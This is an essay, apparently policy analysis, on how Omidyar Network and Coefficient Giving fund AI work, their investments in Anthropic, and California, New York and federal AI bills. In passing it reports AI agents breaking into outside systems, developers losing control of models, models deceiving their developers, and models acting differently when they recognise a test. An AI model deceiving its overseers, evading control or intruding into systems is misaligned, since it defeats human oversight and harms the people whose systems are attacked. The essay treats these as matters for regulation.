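Omidyar Network (2024) lists "Representation matters profoundly" among its core beliefs and praises Anthropic for consulting 1,000 Americans on the written principles that guide its chatbot, Claude. The MacArthur Foundation is one of Omidyar Network's partners in Humanity AI. Its president, John Palfrey, favors "community-rooted approaches" and argues that people make better choices about technology when they start from human needs rather than a race for dominance.

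Coefficient Giving relies more on specialists, both on its staff and among the people it funds. Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint from engineers, who say it is hard to turn calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" into changes to a model.

Both sides are right about some questions. Whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test is a technical question that polling can't settle. But a warehouse worker knows how scheduling software treats them, which an AI researcher may not know. Neither the researcher nor the worker has special authority on how much to sacrifice now for people who aren't yet born.

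Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment shows why raw public opinion is a poor guide to priorities. Participants reasonably rated catastrophes as less likely than immediate harms, but they rated the impact of the two, if they happened, about equally. Extinction would eliminate every job and do much more harm, so probably many participants weren't comparing the outcomes carefully. A funder that relied on those ratings would spend too little on the worst cases.

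Expert judgment has its own weaknesses. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave human-level AI a 5% chance of leading to an outcome like extinction. A median can hide wide disagreement, and knowing how to build AI doesn't make anyone good at forecasting its effects on society. Many of these researchers also work for the companies whose products they are judging.

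The funders differ less in practice than in how they describe themselves. Before entering a field, MacArthur asks whether the problem is meaningful and whether philanthropy is well suited to help, which is similar to Coefficient Giving's criteria of importance and tractability. Omidyar Network doesn't accept unsolicited proposals, so its own staff still decide which affected people get money to speak for themselves.

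A funder could narrow the disagreement by giving a representative group of citizens several days of briefings, then having them and a panel of specialists rank the same proposals. If the citizens moved toward the specialists' ranking, the two groups had mostly differed in what they knew. If they didn't, the remaining gap would be about values, and experts have no better claim than anyone else to settle that.

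### May a funder own part of a company it wants held to account?

Both funders' donors have invested in Anthropic, one of the companies that AI regulation would bind. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* gives the fullest account of Omidyar Network's purchase. Soon after a boardroom crisis at OpenAI in late 2023, Kubzansky heard that Anthropic was raising money and called someone he knew there to ask whether the company would like an investor who cared about its mission as well as the returns. He was too late for that round, but the estate of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, was soon selling the exchange's nearly 30 million Anthropic shares.

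Kubzansky called Darren Walker, then president of the Ford Foundation, and nearly a dozen other foundation heads. Some couldn't get approval in time. Others doubted that they could make any difference and asked why such a rich company needed their money. In March 2024 three foundations bought in:

| Buyer | Amount | Approximate shares at $30 each |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | $5 million | 167,000 |
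| Omidyar Network | $1.5 million | 50,000 |
| Nathan Cummings Foundation | $1 million | 33,000 |
| All three | $7.5 million | 250,000 |

The estate's sale raised $884 million, or roughly $30 a share. That price reconciles two published share counts that seem to conflict. Omidyar Network's announcement gives just under 50,000, which must be its own shares alone, while ImpactAlpha gives just under 250,000 for the group.

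Kubzansky mainly wanted workers to have a say when companies bring in AI. He imagined Anthropic giving its business customers a guide to doing this well. Omidyar Network also hoped that investors who shared Anthropic's mission would help protect its commitment to safety, even if they owned only a small share of the company.

He admitted that they would have little influence, telling ImpactAlpha, "We're under no illusions." Together, the three foundations' purchases made up less than 1% of the estate's sale, while Amazon alone had put $4 billion into Anthropic. The foundations got no side agreements committing the company to social goals. Their money also went to FTX's estate rather than to Anthropic, so they couldn't expect even the gratitude a new investor might. Omidyar Network praised the trust that oversees some of Anthropic's board seats for shielding the company from investors, but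 the trust also limits the influence of small, well-meaning ones.

The buyers saw a risk of "impact washing", in which their reputations would make Anthropic look responsible even if it broke its promises. All three said they would sell their shares if it did. Selling might embarrass Anthropic, but it would cost the company nothing directly, since another investor would buy the shares.

Omidyar Network's $1.5 million stake in Anthropic was too small to matter much to its finances when it bought in, but it could matter more now. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Multiplying 50,000 shares by the current price wouldn't give a reliable value for the stake, because Anthropic may have split its shares since 2024 and Omidyar Network may have sold some.

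Existential-risk funders invested in Anthropic earlier. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Moskovitz has since reportedly moved his stake into a nonprofit vehicle, so he wouldn't personally profit from a rise in the share price. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but if the proceeds pay for grants, a strict law that hurt Anthropic's profits could still leave less money for the causes he supports.

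Anthropic's wealth may create a bigger conflict of interest. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees will be free to sell or donate most of their shares next spring. Nobody knows which causes they will choose. If much of the money goes to AI safety, many of the people who test Anthropic's models or lobby for laws to restrain it could depend on its share price for their funding.

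Owning shares doesn't prove that a funder has become less critical of a company. Better evidence would come from comparing how similar groups, with and without funders who hold Anthropic shares, respond when the company opposes a bill or has a security failure. For Omidyar Network, a simpler check is whether Anthropic ever gives its customers the guide to involving workers that Kubzansky asked for.

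## Where their grantees campaigned together

Advocates close to both funders have lobbied for several of the same AI laws since 2024. They started in California, where many of the largest AI companies are based, with a bill that combined safeguards against catastrophe with measures to limit corporate power.

### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 dealt with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Three outside groups co-sponsored it, which in California means they helped develop the bill and campaigned for it. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has supported. Another was Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. Pluribus News names its parent organization as an Omidyar Network grantee, although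 some of that money may have arrived after the SB 1047 campaign. The third was Encode Justice, a youth-led group since renamed Encode.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the March version of the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and others likely to match their performance. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties. If it couldn't, it had to protect the model from theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. It could not train or release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

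SB 1047 would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips, and most universities and startups have to rent them from a few cloud companies, some of which sell AI themselves. CalCompute would have been a cheaper alternative. The bill would also have required frontier developers and cloud companies to publish their prices, which Senator Scott Wiener's office said would stop them from charging some customers unfairly. These provisions suited a group that worries about monopoly. CalCompute also suited the safety side, since its first listed purpose was to study how to deploy large models safely.

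Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, the co-sponsors regret the veto for different reasons. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund warns that catastrophic threats could appear quickly. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, blames a rich industry protecting its profits. In its own statement, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), her group also laments a lost chance to widen access to AI.

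Newsom had objected that SB 1047 set strict standards by model size without properly considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). He had a point about present-day harms, because a program that wrongly rejects loan applicants can be far too small for the bill to cover, but Wiener didn't write it for such programs. As the Carnegie Endowment (2024) explained, other state bills were meant to curb harmful outputs, such as misinformation and discrimination, while SB 1047 focused mainly on how companies developed their models.

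Omidyar Network does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 1047. Its support for Economic Security California Action's parent isn't an endorsement of the bill, because a funder can pay for a group's general work without agreeing with every bill the group sponsors.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their report. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 along with the Secure AI Project, another advocacy group. The Transformer article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called the bill "watered-down", and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described its approach as "very light-touch".

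| | SB 1047 (March 2024 version) | SB 53 (September 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations; strictest duties only for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main safety duty | Don't train or release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it |
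| Ability to shut a model down | Required unless the developer can rule out hazards | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of development cost, then 30% | $1 million |
| CalCompute | Included | Included, if legislators fund it |
| Rules on pricing | Included | Not included |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. To satisfy opponents, Wiener dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) blames technology industry lobbying for the weaker text.

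One of the cuts looks worse now than it did in 2025. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 injured nobody, so a developer might not have to report a similar incident unless it fell into another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

AI safety groups, unions, civil society organizations and Anthropic supported SB 53, again partly because of CalCompute. The bill assigned a 14-member consortium to plan the cluster and reserved three seats for labor organizations and three for ethicists, consumer advocates and others who speak for the public.

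Omidyar Network (2025) announced its support for SB 53 on September 12, 2025, a week after Senator Scott Wiener's last amendments, although it later dated the endorsement to August. Newsom signed the bill on September 29. In Omidyar Network's October list of the year's victories, the entry for SB 53 mentions CalCompute and whistleblower protection but not catastrophic risk. Before the signing, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, had emphasized a "world-first" duty to disclose dangerous deception by AI systems, which is closer to the safety community's concerns. It also quoted Kubzansky alongside Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control.

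Omidyar Network wrote more directly about extreme harm when it endorsed New York's RAISE Act that October. The bill would require major developers to plan how to keep their systems from enabling widespread harm, automated crime or bioweapons, and to disclose when a system behaved dangerously or was stolen. The state attorney general could sue companies that didn't comply. In the announcement, Kubzansky compared safety plans to seat belts and drug trials. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, with changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

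### The fight over preemption

Preemption is when a federal rule overrides state laws or bars states from making their own. Broad preemption could undo both sides' victories, such as SB 53 and state laws on children's privacy.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to put a moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's budget bill. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Omidyar Network had opposed the moratorium, and afterward Kubzansky thanked "partners". These included Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode, which both work on AI safety, and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Tech Oversight receives money from Omidyar Network, but the other two may not, since "partners" may mean only that the groups campaigned on the same side.

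Both funders have given money to the research lab EleutherAI, which didn't sponsor these bills. Open Philanthropy has funded the lab's work on how models function internally.

Narrower preemption could divide the alliance. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban would probably cover SB 53, but many state laws on how employers or landlords use AI might survive.

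Safety groups would therefore lose state laws they had fought for, but they would gain an audit requirement that SB 53 lacks. Large developers would have to let federally licensed auditors check them twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). At least one safety group still complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Omidyar Network also wants national standards, but in 2025 Kubzansky said they should build on what the states had done.

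The campaign for preemption, which would have Congress override state AI laws, has wealthy backers. Stan (2026) reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's president helps fund a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that supports preemption. OpenAI's top strategist calls state-by-state regulation "reverse federalism".

Congress did little about AI safety in September 2026, despite a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Instead, the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord with Trump that promised internal controls and outside auditors.

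The states have gone further. In July, Illinois passed a law requiring annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In September, Newsom ordered California agencies to develop AI safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

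Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members to want heavy regulation but points out that Trump could veto it. Londono thinks this leaves room for a lighter law. The industry would probably want preemption in return for supporting a lighter law, so a bargain like Obernolte and Trahan's could easily come back.

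### SB 813

Some Omidyar Network grantees began by opposing SB 813, a California bill about who should check AI systems. In the original 2025 version, the attorney general would approve private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would protect a developer from almost any lawsuit over injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway. If one of those cars killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the software's developer. Fathom, the group sponsoring the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

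TechEquity and a technology project run by California Common Cause opposed the bill, arguing that companies make products safe partly because they fear being sued. Omidyar Network funds both organizations.

By 2026 Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, had removed the legal shield. A new state commission would set standards, and independent auditors would check AI systems against them. Under amendments McNerney accepted that summer, an audit would count as evidence in a lawsuit but wouldn't decide the case.

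Omidyar Network supported this version in June. In a letter to McNerney, Deb (2026) praised a voluntary system in which the state would choose goals such as safety and privacy and independent experts would test whether AI systems met them. Among AI safety groups, the Alliance for Secure AI also supported the bill, and Encode and the Secure AI Project said they would if McNerney amended it. Encode did not reject outside audits, but it wanted legislators to choose some of the commission's members because the governor would have appointed most of them. McNerney gave the speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each.

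A later version of the bill omitted the commission. According to CalMatters, a state agency would instead designate expert auditors, with a deadline of January 2028 to start the system. The Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate approved the final text by 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. Newsom signed it in September 2026 along with AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it thought a separate California system would add to a patchwork of rules.

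California still gives frontier developers more freedom than Illinois does, because SB 813 helps establish who is qualified to audit AI without requiring every frontier developer to hire an auditor. The system may first be used regularly for child safety. SB 1119, which Newsom signed the same month, requires operators of companion chatbots to have outsiders audit how well they protect children. If those auditors gain experience and a good reputation, legislators may find it easier to require audits for catastrophic risk.

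### Bills that only one side cared about

Much of Omidyar Network's work on legislation has little to do with catastrophe. The criteria in Omidyar Network's *Policy Positions & Endorsements* are competition, privacy, inclusion, consumer protection, workers' rights and transparency. It endorsed 17 AI-related bills in California in 2025, later withdrawing one endorsement, and Newsom signed nine. Besides SB 53, these were:

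- AB 325 and SB 763, which apply antitrust law to price-fixing by algorithm and raise the penalties for breaking that law;
- SB 361 and AB 566, which make data brokers disclose more and browsers offer a single way to refuse the sale of personal data;
- AB 56 and AB 853, which require warning labels on social media for minors and labels on AI-generated content;
- AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously;
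- AB 940, which promotes quantum technology and the jobs it might bring.

AB 316 is the bill most likely to interest existential-risk funders. Under it, a company whose AI agent damaged someone else's computers could no longer escape liability by saying the agent had acted on its own. Coefficient Giving's leaders judge regulation by whether it would help prevent a catastrophe, and the other bills would do little to prevent one.

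None of the nine, as Omidyar Network describes them, limits how employers can use AI on their workers, even though fair labor standards were part of its slate. California passed such a law a year later, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, which forbids employers to rely on AI alone to discipline or fire workers. Omidyar Network also continued to endorse bills outside frontier safety that year, including SB 1159, which it said would protect the public's ability to take part in open government (Omidyar Network, 2026).

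Economic Security California Action works on both agendas. Its 2025 press release, *California Legislature Advances Bills to Democratize AI Access*, promoted both SB 53 and the price-fixing bill, AB 325. AB 325 had just passed a Senate committee 5 to 2 along party lines, whereas an earlier version of SB 53 had passed the full Senate 37 to 0. Safety groups therefore have a practical reason to stay out of fights over prices, because taking part could lose Republican votes for safety bills.

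### The "echo chamber" charge

Adam Kovacevich runs the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition that opposed SB 1047, SB 53 and the original SB 813. He told Pluribus News that funders such as Omidyar Network invest in several nonprofits to create "kind of an echo chamber". A legislator who gets letters from five groups funded by the same foundation may think they reached the same view independently.

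Some of Omidyar Network's grantees replied in the same article. Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, said the funding gives groups like hers a chance against much richer companies. Olle said Omidyar Network's "superpower" was bringing advocates together and then trusting them to lead. Her answer partly supports Kovacevich, because bringing advocates together is one way to coordinate them.

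SB 813 is evidence against the stronger form of the charge, that Omidyar Network runs an echo chamber. Pluribus News names five California advocacy groups as Omidyar Network grantees, and none of them appears among the bill's registered supporters in the Assembly committee's analysis of July 2026, though Omidyar Network itself does. If it were coordinating its grantees, it would presumably have had more of them send letters of support. The groups may have been busy with other bills, and many of them did support SB 53. But so did unions and Anthropic, and no single foundation funds all of those supporters.

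Effective altruists have faced a similar charge. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention away from present-day harms. The concern is stronger in Washington than in Sacramento because a fellow in a congressional office can help write a law that an outside group can only ask for. But the funding alone doesn't show that any fellow changed a bill.

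Companies can create the same false impression of independent agreement, since a large company may belong to several trade associations that all write to the same committee. Legislators could address this by requiring every group that takes a position on a bill to name its largest funders, whether foundations or companies.
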